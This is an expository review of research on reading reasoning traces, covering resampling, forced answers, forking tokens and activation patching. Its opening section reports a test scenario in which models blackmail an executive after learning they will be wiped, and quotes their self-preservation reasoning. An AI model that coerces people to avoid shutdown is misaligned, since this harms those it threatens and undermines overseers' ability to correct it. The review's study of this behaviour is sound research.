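A model may skip a sentence at one point and write it later. In *Thought Branches*, from October 2025, Macar and colleagues measure this with a score called resilience. They resample from the sentence's position and look for a sentence with a similar meaning anywhere in the new continuation. If they find one, they resample again from there. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives. They measure the sentence's effect by comparing the original trace only with runs in which the content never returns.

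Macar and colleagues applied this to a test scenario from Anthropic in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that the company will wipe it that afternoon, and it finds emails showing that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, sooner than any other kind. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001–0.003, less than removing plans did. On this evidence, the statements about survival did little to cause the blackmail. But the emails announcing the wipe stayed in the prompt in every run, so removing the statements did not remove what prompted them. Macar and colleagues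 call the result a null finding and say it does not settle whether self-preservation plays a part inside the models.

### Sentences the model would not have written

The same study tested whether adding a sentence of doubt or ethical concern to the trace can change the model's decision. Some of the added sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, Macar and colleagues sampled candidates from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

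Handwritten (off-policy) sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while some kinds of resampled (on-policy) sentence eliminated it. The two types differed less in their effect on the text just after the insertion. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones, but it changed its plan after 64.7% and 67.4%, respectively.

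The model receives only the text, so who wrote a sentence cannot directly affect its output. The resampled sentences must have differed from the handwritten ones in wording or in how well they fitted the context. A weak response to a handwritten sentence therefore does not show that the model ignores its own reasoning.

### Moving hinted reasoning to a question without the hint

Shen and colleagues found that forced answers matched the final answer almost immediately when the prompt contained a hint, but the model could have copied the hint each time it was forced to answer. Macar and colleagues removed the hint before taking their measurements. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions, with and without a remark that a professor favoured a wrong option. They kept 40 questions on which the remark made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that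 option. For each question, they picked a reasoning trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

Macar and colleagues then cut each trace after every sentence, appended the part before the cut to the question without the hint, and ran 100 continuations. The share ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they included more of the trace, and no single sentence accounted for the whole effect. The hint also appeared to discourage the model from reconsidering, since "Wait" occurred 30% less often in hinted traces. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices along the way, and contrast it with post-hoc reasoning.

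The rise alone is weak evidence, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and the last sentences of such a trace may state it outright. Its gradual shape is more informative, because it shows that the early sentences contained only part of the bias. An experimenter could find out how much of the rise is due to the hint by running the same test on unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers.

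### Forks

Resampling can also trace a change in the model's likely answer to a single token. In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues took one GPT-3.5 response and, at each token, sampled continuations from every reasonably probable alternative. They called a token a forking token if replacing it with a probable alternative led to a very different outcome. In one example, the most likely answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. Then the distribution of answers concentrated on another actress, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks, which a reader would be unlikely to pick out as turning points.

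A fork fits the averaging rule, because R before the fork is the average of R over its branches. But the rule assumes that the program draws each token at random. The base paths in *Forking Fast* are greedy: the program always took the most probable token. If one token has a probability of 0.4 and several others share the remaining 0.6, a greedy path takes the 0.4 token even when all the others lead to a different answer. R can therefore drift systematically along a greedy path.

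Using hundreds of samples per position, Bigelow and colleagues found in *Forking Fast* that R was flat or changed slowly along most of a path, with sudden changes at a few forks. Their method therefore saves samples by looking for abrupt changes and then pooling the answers from neighbouring positions between them. With five samples at every fourth token, the pooled estimates were as accurate as raw estimates from about five times as many samples. Pooling gave no advantage at the largest forks, and wider spacing tended to miss forks. With 30 samples per position, the error near forks rose from 0.067 to 0.159 when the spacing grew from 4 tokens to 16. These results come from multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, and longer traces may behave differently.

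### Which answer is ahead

Many studies reduce the answer distribution to its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues show that entropy doesn't identify which answer a model favors, since it is the same whether the model gives A a 90% chance and B a 10% chance or the reverse. They therefore track the whole of R, using 16 continuations every 16 tokens, for 16 models on four sets of mathematics and science questions.

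They classify each trace by when the correct answer was the most probable one. In a "rescue", the correct answer starts behind and finishes ahead, and in an "escape", it starts ahead and finishes behind. A "stochastic miss" is a wrong answer from a trace in which the correct answer was still ahead at the last reading, and a "fragile success" is a correct answer from a trace in which it was behind at that point. Models with similar accuracy could have quite different mixtures of these types, and traces from one model on one task varied more than the averages for different models did.

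Small samples make some of these labels uncertain. If two answers have true probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less probable one will be ahead in about a quarter of samples of 16. Some of the apparent changes in the leading answer must therefore be noise.

### Using consistency to choose an answer

Continuations can also help identify correct answers. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, split a greedy trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and ran one continuation from each break. Taking the most frequent answer instead of the original trace's answer raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on AIME 2024 and up to 10 on AIME 2025, although it lowered accuracy in a few cases. The continuations' answers also varied less on problems that the original trace had solved correctly.

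Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is four problems. Most of the benefit probably comes from combining many answers, because by the averaging rule, one continuation from a fixed point in an ordinary sampled trace is on average no more accurate than a fresh run. Each continuation could also use up to 8,192 new tokens, so continuations from late in a trace had a higher total token limit than the original run. Each prefix contributes only one answer, so the counts do not estimate R at any single prefix.

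Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, need only one continuation per trace. They cut each trace after three-quarters of its tokens, have the model finish it again, and check whether it gives the same answer. The new answer is a draw from R at the cut, so the fraction of traces that repeat their original answer estimates the average probability of that answer under R at the cut.

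| Model and benchmark | Correct answers that returned | Wrong answers that returned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% |

Resampling reproduced correct answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the last row of the table shows the smallest gap. Iwase and colleagues compared correct and wrong traces for the same problem, so easy problems don't explain the difference. It may be partly because a problem usually has many possible wrong answers, so each is less likely to turn up twice. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced a wrong answer less than a quarter of the time, even with three-quarters of the reasoning already in place. On the AIME questions it did so more than half the time, so a repeated answer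 can still be wrong.

When they gave repeated answers more weight in a vote, they got nearly all the benefit of ordinary majority voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. They also prove that, when there are only two possible answers, a weighted vote can give the correct one even if most runs get it wrong. With the return rates in the second row of the table, just over 25% of runs would need to be right for the vote to give the correct answer.

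### Cost

An experimenter who runs N continuations every s tokens along a trace of K tokens generates about N(K/s + 1) continuations. Each one is roughly as long as the reasoning that remains, so the total number of generated tokens grows in proportion to NK²/s and quadruples when the trace doubles in length.

Resampling takes far more compute than forcing an answer, which for a multiple-choice question needs only one pass at each cut. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences in one trace would take 14,400 continuations and about 30 million tokens, if the continuations were as long as the text they replaced. The main dataset in *Forking Fast* took 1.77 billion tokens for 100 questions and two models, or nearly 9 million per trace.

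Macar and colleagues say that the main limitation of resampling is the compute it requires, and that it currently suits offline analysis better than live monitoring. They took fewer samples per sentence when they wanted the typical effect of a kind of sentence. To study how a model screens job applicants, they collected 500 traces for each version of a résumé, ran one continuation from every sentence, then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified, for example, made the model more likely to refuse an interview. This method gives a usable average for each group, but a single continuation gives almost no information about R at any particular prefix. Predicting the alternative paths from activations would take even less compute, if the activations contain enough information about them.

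## Why do forced answers and resampled answers disagree?

A forcing suffix often fails to extract a correct answer that free continuations from the same prefix reach. Wang and Zhu conclude from this detection–extraction gap that the model knows the answer before it can say it. But the model may not have worked out the answer yet, and may do so only while generating the free continuations.

### The gap in five set-ups

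Wang and Zhu tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with thinking mode on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B. Their main benchmarks were MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. They cut each trace at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. At each cut they ran eight free continuations and forced one answer by adding the suffix "Therefore, the final answer is" and an open box for the answer. The model had to fill the box within 64 tokens.

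The table shows the percentage of correct answers from complete runs and at the 10% cut.

| Model | MATH-500, complete | MATH-500, resampled | MATH-500, forced | GPQA, complete | GPQA, resampled | GPQA, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 76 | 70 | 25 | 77 | 64 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 90 | 74 | 21 | 74 | 60 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 82 | 75 | 34 | 81 | 73 | 34 |
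| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 91 | 76 | 29 | 79 | 65 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96 | 92 | 22 | 84 | 82 | 19 |

GPT-OSS-120B has the largest gap on MATH-500, at 70 percentage points. Its gap narrows to 55 points at the 20% cut, 38 at 30%, 12 at 50% and 6 at 70%. The exact sizes are uncertain for some models. For Qwen3-32B with thinking, the gap at the 10% cut is 41 points based on the figures above, but 54 in another of Wang and Zhu's tables.

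The gap narrows because forced answers become more accurate. On 50 problems with Qwen3-32B, forced accuracy rose from 32% after the first 2% of the trace to 91% at the halfway point. Resampled accuracy was about 90% at both points.

### Two wrong forced answers

Wang and Zhu describe two problems on which all eight continuations from the 10% cut were correct but the forced answer was wrong. One asks for the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The terms can be paired:

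(1 − 2) + (3 − 4) + … + (99 − 100) = 50 × (−1) = −50.

The forced answer was 50, which Wang and Zhu classify as a dropped sign. But 50 is also the number of pairs, so the model may have given an intermediate value. The forced answer stayed at 50 through 80% of the trace. If −50 had already appeared in the trace by then, unfinished work could not explain the error.

The other problem defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The steps are:

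f(1) = 2, f(2) = 4, f(4) = 16, f(16) = 65,536, and √65,536 = 256.

The forced answer was 4, which is the result of the second step. Wang and Zhu identify it as f(1), but f(1) is 2. A model that had reached 4 would still have to calculate two powers and a square root.

Wang and Zhu sorted 208 such failures by Qwen3-32B into outputs of one or two characters (59%), recognisable intermediate results (30%) and near misses such as a wrong sign (11%). The first group may also include intermediate results, since some, such as "4" and "50", are that short. Wang and Zhu compare the model to a student who has to stop mid-calculation and writes down whatever is on the scratch pad. That student doesn't know the answer yet, so the comparison fits unfinished work better than it fits their conclusion.

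### What the bound explains

Wang and Zhu relate the gap to total-variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For resampled and forced answers from a prefix x, it is half the sum of the differences:

d(R, F) = ½ Σ |R(a | x) − F(a | x)|, summed over every answer a.

This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that R and F give to any set of answers. The correct answer on its own is one such set, so

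R(correct | x) − F(correct | x) ≤ d(R, F).

In the invented 17 × 24 example, the differences were 0.59 for 340, 0.65 for 408 and 0.06 for everything else. Half their sum is 0.65, which equals the difference for the correct answer, 408.

The measured gap is therefore a lower bound on the distance. Wang and Zhu attribute the distance to the suffix, but a forced run also lacks the rest of the reasoning that a free run contains. One model might have computed 408 but copy 340 because of the suffix, while another might not have done the addition. If both have the same F and R, they have the same gap and the same distance, so we can't use the bound to tell them apart.

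Their measurements also don't quite match the quantities in the bound. They take the most probable token at each step of a forced answer, so a correct answer with a probability of 0.45 may never appear if a wrong one has 0.55. They sometimes define the gap using the share of problems on which most continuations succeed, but the bound requires the average success rate.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, derive an exact equation for the gap. Suppose that forcing an answer at the end of a complete trace returns the model's final answer. F and R then agree at the end. R has no expected drift along the way, so on average F must close the whole gap:

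R(correct | x) − F(correct | x) = the expected change in F(correct) from x to the end of the trace.

The gap therefore predicts how much further reasoning will improve the forced answer. It can also be negative. At 379 points where a model with 1.5 billion parameters already gave a correct forced answer, only 96.4% of its continuations were correct. Like the bound, the equation holds whether the suffix or unfinished reasoning made the forced answer wrong.

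### How well the model does without the prefix

The averaging rule for R implies that continuations from an early prefix should, on average, succeed as often as fresh runs with the same sampling settings and token limits. We should therefore expect a capable model to have high resampled accuracy at the 10% cut, whether or not the first 10% contains the answer.

Wang and Zhu report a baseline with an empty prefix for problems the model could solve at least sometimes. On MATH-500, a majority vote over eight fresh runs of Qwen3-32B was correct 87.6% of the time, compared with 89.0% for continuations from the 10% cut. On GPQA-Diamond, the figures were 71.5% and 73.4%, and for GPT-OSS-120B they were 78.3% and 81.7%.

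The comparison is imperfect. Voting usually raises accuracy, which favours the fresh runs, but the baseline may be too low, because the vote scored 71.8% over all of MATH-500 while one complete run scored 82%. Either way, the first tenth of the trace added little. Wang and Zhu accept this for MATH-500 and say the prefix mainly saves tokens there, but they still interpret the result as a sign that the model had already computed the answer. It might have done so while reading the question, but R cannot show this.

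They also damaged the prefixes of 50 problems to see whether the continuations would suffer. The table gives the percentage of correct continuations.

| Change to the prefix | 10% cut | 50% cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Remove the last 20% | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Shuffle the last 30% | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Replace 30% of tokens at random | 94.8 | 88.5 |

Wang and Zhu conclude that the answer is "deeply embedded" in the model's state. But the question was intact, so the model could solve the problem again. Removing the whole prefix made a difference of only about 1.4 points in the baseline comparison, so it isn't surprising that damaging part of it also had little effect. The larger loss at the 50% cut suggests either that longer prefixes contain more information the model uses or that more random text disrupts the model more.

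Scrambling the trace harms forced answers much more than resampled ones. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) forced answers from five models on multiple-choice questions. Complete traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points over no reasoning. The same tokens in random order raised it by at most 11 points, and random tokens by at most 4. A trace from a different question often lowered accuracy, in one case by 18 points. The two studies used different tasks and scrambled different amounts of text, but we would expect this contrast if forced answers depend on work already in the trace while free continuations can redo it.

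The gap should also be small on tasks that need little calculation. Forecasting seems to be one, since forced answers there were nearly as accurate as answers given after reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues found that for most questions, the reasoning mainly concentrated probability on the answer that was already most likely.

### How much the suffix matters

Wang and Zhu tried five suffixes on 100 MATH-500 problems, again at the 10% cut. Forced accuracy ranged from 5% to 41% for Qwen3-32B with thinking, from 16% to 29% for Qwen3-8B without thinking, and from 0% to 26% for GPT-OSS-120B. Suffixes that opened a box or read "answer is" generally did best. Every suffix was added to the same prefixes, so a score of 0% with one suffix doesn't show that GPT-OSS-120B had no useful information. But even the best suffix for each model left gaps of 39, 49 and 68 points.

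They also ranked the suffixes by how unnatural they expected them to be, and this order perfectly matched the order by average gap. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they ranked the suffixes by their own judgement. For Qwen3-8B, the two suffixes with the largest gaps were in the opposite order.

A comparison with Ballon and colleagues suggests that forcing an answer in the model's own format helps. In Wang and Zhu's study, GPT-OSS-120B's forced answers after a tenth of its trace scored 19% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. Ballon and colleagues instead closed the model's reasoning channel, opened its answer channel and compared the probabilities of the letters. With no reasoning at all, their five models, including GPT-OSS-120B, scored between 30.8% and 42.3%. GPT-OSS-120B therefore scored at least 11 points higher than in Wang and Zhu's study, despite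 having none of its trace. Even 42.3% would be far below the 82% from resampling.

Ballon and colleagues also found a failure that was clearly due to format. About 27% of Qwen3-8B's traces contained a boxed answer, which disrupted the forced choice of a single letter and made the model favour "A". As a result, its forced accuracy was lower on the complete trace than at the 90% cut. A complete trace normally states its answer, so the forced choice failed to recover information the model already had. *ThinkLess* (2025), a study of early stopping, reports a similar problem. Ending the reasoning early led to malformed outputs, many of which proved correct once the researchers fixed the format by hand.

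The suffix therefore explains part of the gap. On mathematics problems with several steps left, the unfinished steps probably explain more. Changing the suffix never brought the accuracy of forced answers close to that of resampled answers, but adding more of the trace did.

### When the latest text misleads

A forced answer can be wrong even when the model could have given the right one a moment earlier. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points where their small model's forced answer was correct and inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and that the answer was a wrong value, W. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct only 32.2% of the time and were W 64.4% of the time. Free continuations from the same text were correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

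In these wrong forced answers, the model seems to have repeated the latest claim. Missing computation can't explain the errors, since the model could already answer correctly one sentence earlier. In the continuations, the model may have recovered the right answer from earlier in the trace or worked it out again, so the experiment does not show that it kept the correct answer throughout.

The position of a claim affects how often a model follows it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) added a conflicting answer to worked solutions of arithmetic problems. Models followed the wrong answer 5% of the time when it came at the beginning, 1% in the middle and 39% at the end. In a smaller comparison of 100 trials, a final sentence that contained no answer had no such effect. Forced answers such as 4 and 50 could arise in the same way if those numbers had just appeared in the trace.

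Ballon and colleagues tested whether models could recover from another model's mistakes. They took partial traces where one model's forced answer was wrong and gave them to a second, usually stronger model. The second model either answered at once or continued reasoning before it answered. The table shows the range across pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond.

| Share of trace supplied | Outcome | Answer at once | Continue reasoning |
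|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Correct answer | 21–34% | 43–68% |
| 20% | Same wrong answer | 28–51% | 15–33% |
| 80% | Correct answer | 16–25% | 26–50% |
| 80% | Same wrong answer | 50–66% | 30–57% |

Continuing the partial trace clearly helped, but recovery was far from complete, especially from long prefixes. The second model hadn't written the trace, so it had no earlier reasoning of its own to retrieve a correct answer from. It could have inferred the answer from the question, but the low scores for immediate answers suggest that it usually needed the extra reasoning.

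Recovery falls between the 20% and 80% cuts partly because of the choice of questions. If the first model is still wrong after 80% of its trace, the question is likely to be hard. To measure how much the wrong text itself lowers the second model's accuracy, an experimenter would also need to test that model on the same questions with no partial trace.

### When the model keeps reasoning after the cut

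Some researchers force an answer by inserting only the marker that closes the reasoning, but this does not always work. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker wherever one of two early-stopping methods indicated that the model was ready to answer. One method requires a confident trial answer, and the other requires three matching trial answers in a row.

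Koh and colleagues counted how often the model later wrote a second closing marker, a sign that it had kept reasoning in what should have been its answer. Averaged over five benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did this in 16% of runs with the first method and 28% with the second, and QwQ-32B did it in 34% and 23%. Two other models did it less than 3% of the time. It never happened when a model closed its reasoning by itself.

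Cutting the reasoning off earlier made a model more likely to resume it. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek model resumed reasoning in about 40% of the runs where at least 90% of the reasoning had been removed. The resumed reasoning was typically 836 tokens long and used "Wait" three times, compared with 4,674 tokens and 22 uses on AIME problems.

The extra reasoning sometimes improved the answer. In the 99 MATH-500 runs where the DeepSeek model resumed reasoning, it was correct 91.9% of the time. Koh and colleagues then made the model pay more attention to the closing marker. It then resumed in only 19% of these runs, and accuracy fell to 79.8%. The same change slightly raised accuracy in the other runs, so it was not harmful in general. In some of the resumed runs, the model evidently still needed the reasoning that the cut had removed.

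Telling the model to stop may not be enough either. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept the first quarter of each trace and added a statement that the model had enough information to answer. Total token use fell only to about 75% of the original, which implies that the model wrote about half the length of the original trace after the cue.

A supposedly forced answer of this kind can include hundreds or thousands of tokens of new reasoning, in which case it measures something close to R. Opening an answer box after the marker reduced how often Koh and colleagues' DeepSeek model resumed reasoning from 16.3% to 1.6%. An explicit phrase before the marker reduced it to 0.1%. Wang and Zhu opened a box and allowed at most 64 tokens, so resumed reasoning cannot explain the gap they found. In a study with looser limits, resumed reasoning would make the gap look smaller.

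### Why resampled accuracy falls late in MATH traces

Wang and Zhu found that resampled accuracy on MATH-500 fell between the halfway point and the 90% cut, from 81.0% to 67.5% for Qwen3-32B with thinking and from 91.0% to 79.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose. Wang and Zhu suggest that late tokens in a mathematics trace disturb an answer the model could already reach.

This explanation conflicts with the averaging rule. If the sampling settings are the same, average resampled accuracy at the 90% cut should equal the accuracy of complete runs, which was 82% for Qwen3-32B and 96% for GPT-OSS-120B. If Wang and Zhu had used only correct traces, the average should have risen towards 100%. A fall in average accuracy suggests that the later continuations ran under different conditions.

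The token limit is a likely reason. Wang and Zhu limited each continuation to twice the number of tokens left in the original trace. GPT-OSS-120B's MATH-500 traces averaged 823 tokens, so a cut at 90% left about 82 and allowed a continuation of about 165. If the model rechecked its work, it could reach the limit before giving an answer. GPQA-Diamond traces were two to three times as long, so their continuations had a higher limit.

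Other studies show that such limits can strongly affect results. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, on grade-school arithmetic problems with a 512-token limit, accuracy was 99.0% for runs that finished and 31.8% for runs that did not, although the unfinished runs were probably on harder problems. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, investigated apparent breakthroughs, where continuations suddenly began to succeed partway through a trace. In one group of problems, the model could succeed from a 16-token prefix once the limit for continuations rose from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, so the apparent breakthrough was the point where the remaining work fitted within the limit. Repeating Wang and Zhu's late cuts with a generous limit would show whether the limit caused the decline.

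### Tests that could separate the explanations

The two explanations make different predictions about what would close the gap.

| Test at a fixed prefix | If the answer is present but the suffix blocks it | If the answer is not yet computed |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the suffix | A suitable suffix brings F close to R | F stays well below R with every suffix |
| Allow k more tokens, then force an answer | A few tokens are enough, however many steps remain | More remaining steps require more tokens |
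| Compare R with an empty prefix, on problems the model solves about half the time | R is already close to 0 or 1 | R can stay near one half |

The suffixes should include the model's own format for ending its reasoning. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* offers two different methods. One closes the model's thinking and begins the answer for it, while the other starts a new request that quotes the partial reasoning and asks for the model's best answer. If both gave the same wrong answer, the wording would be less likely to be the cause.

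*VERS* (2026), a study of how to steer reasoning models, reports an experiment close to the test with extra tokens. On 387 questions, the researchers let a model think until its answer had settled, then compared several ways of continuing from the same text. Further thinking gave 53.2% accuracy. Returning the settled answer scored 13.7 points lower, but closing the thinking and letting the model write out an answer scored only 3.9 points lower. Writing out an answer therefore recovered most of the loss without further thinking. The written answer may have contained some working, though, so a proper test would need to limit its length and vary k.

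Meaningless filler tokens could help show what the extra tokens in resampled answers do. Filler gives the network more passes but no place to write intermediate results. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Kimi K2.5 solved 28.7% of systems of equations when it answered directly, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after 25 counting tokens. If filler closed the gap between forced and resampled answers at a prefix, the model could evidently finish the calculation without writing out the steps. If only ordinary text closed it, the model would probably need to write down its intermediate results.

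The choice of filler matters, however. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of word lists, such as animals and colours, reduced a model's accuracy from 90.6% to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped following the required answer format. An experimenter would need to try several fillers and check that the answers remain readable.

The comparison with an empty prefix is most useful on problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, where R has room to change. Even then, an R close to 1 would not prove that the answer is present, because a good plan could also raise R that high. An R near one half would be more informative, because it would show that the prefix had not yet determined the outcome.

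The continuations and the fresh runs also need equal token budgets. Bulut compared them on mathematics problems, counting the prefix toward the budget. Continuing from a long prefix beat starting again in all nine exactly matched cases, with a median advantage of 31 points. With the largest budget tested, fresh runs matched the prefix's success rate in 9 of 13 cases. In those cases, the model needed fewer tokens with the prefix but could also succeed without it.

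## What does patching or steering activations show?

Forcing an answer and resampling both work through the text. Researchers can test whether the activations at a prefix already contain an answer by changing those activations and seeing whether the output changes. These experiments give good evidence of what a model can do with an activation, but weaker evidence of what it was doing with that activation before the change.

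### How activation patching works

In activation patching, the experimenter saves an activation from a source run and copies it into the same layer of a target run, which here has a different prompt:

h(layer l, token j, target run) ← h(layer l, token i, source run).

The later layers process the replacement as if the model had computed it there, and the model then generates text as usual. The experimenter compares the output with what the target run produces without the patch.

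If a model was going to answer wrongly and the patch makes it answer correctly, the saved activation was sufficient for the correct answer, given everything else in that run. Showing that the model needs an activation requires removing it from a run that normally succeeds and seeing the run fail. Neither result establishes that the model was using the activation in its original run. A spare copy of a result could be sufficient even if the model never used it. And if another copy could take over, the model might still succeed without the one it normally uses.

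Swapping one value for another gives better evidence that the model uses the value, as when replacing 340 with 510 in the 17 × 24 example changes the answer to 578. A change to an arbitrary wrong number is much less informative, because general damage to the computation can also cause wrong answers.

### From a reasoned run to a direct answer

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* applies patching to 1,319 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step in the source run and to give only the final number in the target run. For every token of the source run's reasoning, at about half of the layers, the researchers copied that token's activation to the last token of the target prompt. They patched one activation at a time, and after each patch the model could write up to 400 tokens.

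| Model | Correct, direct answer | Correct, with reasoning | At least one patch gives the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

In the last column, the researchers counted a problem as recovered if any single patch worked. A trace of 170 tokens, about the average for Llama, allows roughly 2,700 patches. The researchers had to know the correct answer to tell which patch had worked, so the model couldn't achieve this accuracy by itself.

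With so many attempts, even a very low success rate would produce a high figure. If each patch had a 1 in 500 chance of working, independently of the others, at least one would work on

1 − (499/500)²⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.6%

of problems. The real success rate was much higher than 1 in 500. Even when Llama's trace had ended in a wrong answer, an average of 12.6% of patches led to the correct one, and only six of the 211 wrong traces had no successful patch at all. But about seven out of eight patches from these traces failed. Picking out the successful ones relies on the researchers' knowledge of the answer, so the 99.5% does not measure what the model believed.

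The researchers also tested whether the content of the activations mattered by taking about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replacing each activation with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% of these patches still gave the correct answer, so most of the successes depended on what the activation contained. The success rate was higher when the vector partly kept the original direction, rising to 33.3% at a cosine similarity of 0.25, 67.0% at 0.5 and 82.5% at 0.75.

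Still, 20.7% is more than twice Llama's accuracy without a patch. This may be partly because problems with many successful patches count for more in the control, and those problems may be easier. A random disturbance might also sometimes make the model work through the problem instead of answering immediately. The control doesn't measure how many problems at least one of 2,700 random vectors would recover, which is the figure to compare with 99.5%.

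### Does a patch carry the answer or restart the reasoning?

For both models, patches from late in the trace succeeded least often. We would expect them to succeed most often if a patch mainly carried the answer worked out so far, because forced answers generally become more accurate as more of the trace is available. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Quarter of the trace | Patches that succeed | Outputs with full reasoning | Outputs with only an answer | Answer-only outputs that are correct |
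|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33.6% | 21.9% | 32.9% | 9.1% |
| Second | 25.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% | 8.4% |
| Third | 24.9% | 13.9% | 40.0% | 8.8% |
| Last | 22.0% | 9.8% | 48.6% | 15.3% |

The outputs help explain this pattern. Patches often made the model show its steps, despite an instruction in the target prompt not to. The model was correct 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning and 51.8% when it wrote mainly equations. When it gave an answer alone, it was correct only 10.8% of the time, barely more often than without a patch.

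Multiplying the frequency of each kind of output by its success rate gives a rough breakdown of the successes. Bare answers made up about a tenth of the successes in the first quarter and about a third in the last. In most of the other successes, the model did at least some of the working after the patch.

In one problem, a plane flies 1,200 miles in 3 hours, and the model must work out how many additional hours it would need to fly another 2,000 miles. In the original trace, the model reached the correct answer of 5 hours, but then subtracted the first 3 hours and answered 2. When the researchers patched in an activation from the word "Rate", early in the trace, the model wrote out the two divisions and stopped at 5. The activation came from before the mistake, so the patch may only have given the model a second attempt. The result does not show that the model still favoured 5 when it answered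 2.

The success rate also depended on the type of token. Patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for patches from the results of calculations and 13.2% for patches from the numbers going into them. If patches worked mainly by carrying computed values, we would expect those from results to succeed more often than those from verbs.

The researchers also looked for positions, each defined by layer and how far through the trace it came, that worked across many problems. When the model had plenty of room to write, the best position in the first quarter recovered 71% or 80% of problems, depending on the length limit. No single position in the later quarters recovered more than 24%. A signal to start reasoning would explain this better than a finished answer would, since the model had done little of its written reasoning by the first quarter. The 80% is also close to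 the 84.6% the model achieved when it reasoned normally.

Patches from the last quarter worked best when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, but only if the researchers could choose among at least 50 positions. Late activations therefore seem more likely to carry an answer, though the answer's position varies between problems.

This design can't easily separate the two explanations because the target prompt contains the same question, so the model can solve the problem itself once something prompts it to begin. An experimenter could instead copy an activation from a trace about question A into a direct run on question B. If the model then gave A's answer, the activation would have carried that answer. If the model worked out B's answer, the activation would have conveyed only a general push to reason.

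### Activations from a different question

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) carry out part of this test in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, using a model with only 0.5 billion parameters and 32 arithmetic word problems. They replace the outputs of individual attention heads rather than a whole activation. They save these outputs throughout the trace and copy them into a direct run, just after the words "The answer is".

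Patching one head at a time had little effect, so they combined the heads that seemed most influential. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those from the run with reasoning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q.

D is the KL divergence. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and at most about 0.69.

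| Change to the direct run | Average divergence from the reasoned run |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3865 |
| Patch from the same question | 0.2415 |
| Patch from a different question | 0.2594 |

Patches from a trace on the same question reduced the divergence by 0.145, and patches from a trace on a different question reduced it by 0.127, or 88% as much. Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads carry some signals that support reasoning in general. Given how close the two reductions are, such signals seem to account for most of the effect on this measure.

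The researchers chose the heads by how close each one moved the output to the reasoned run on the target question. They could therefore have selected even the patches from a different question because those patches happened to favour the right token. Random vectors did not produce the same improvement, but the researchers drew only one for each head, so they had fewer chances to find one that did. The measure also covers only the first token of the answer.

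To test whether the model needs these heads, the same study sets their outputs to zero while the model reasons. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0%, whereas zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.5%. On the 32 problems tested, that is 0 correct answers versus 12.

The heads matter for more than reasoning. Without them, the model sometimes failed to write "The answer is" or confused the example in the prompt with the question. Removing them also reduced its accuracy on bare equations from 34.4% to 9.4%, while removing random heads had no effect there. The 0% therefore doesn't show that these heads hold the model's current answer.

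### A direction for each question

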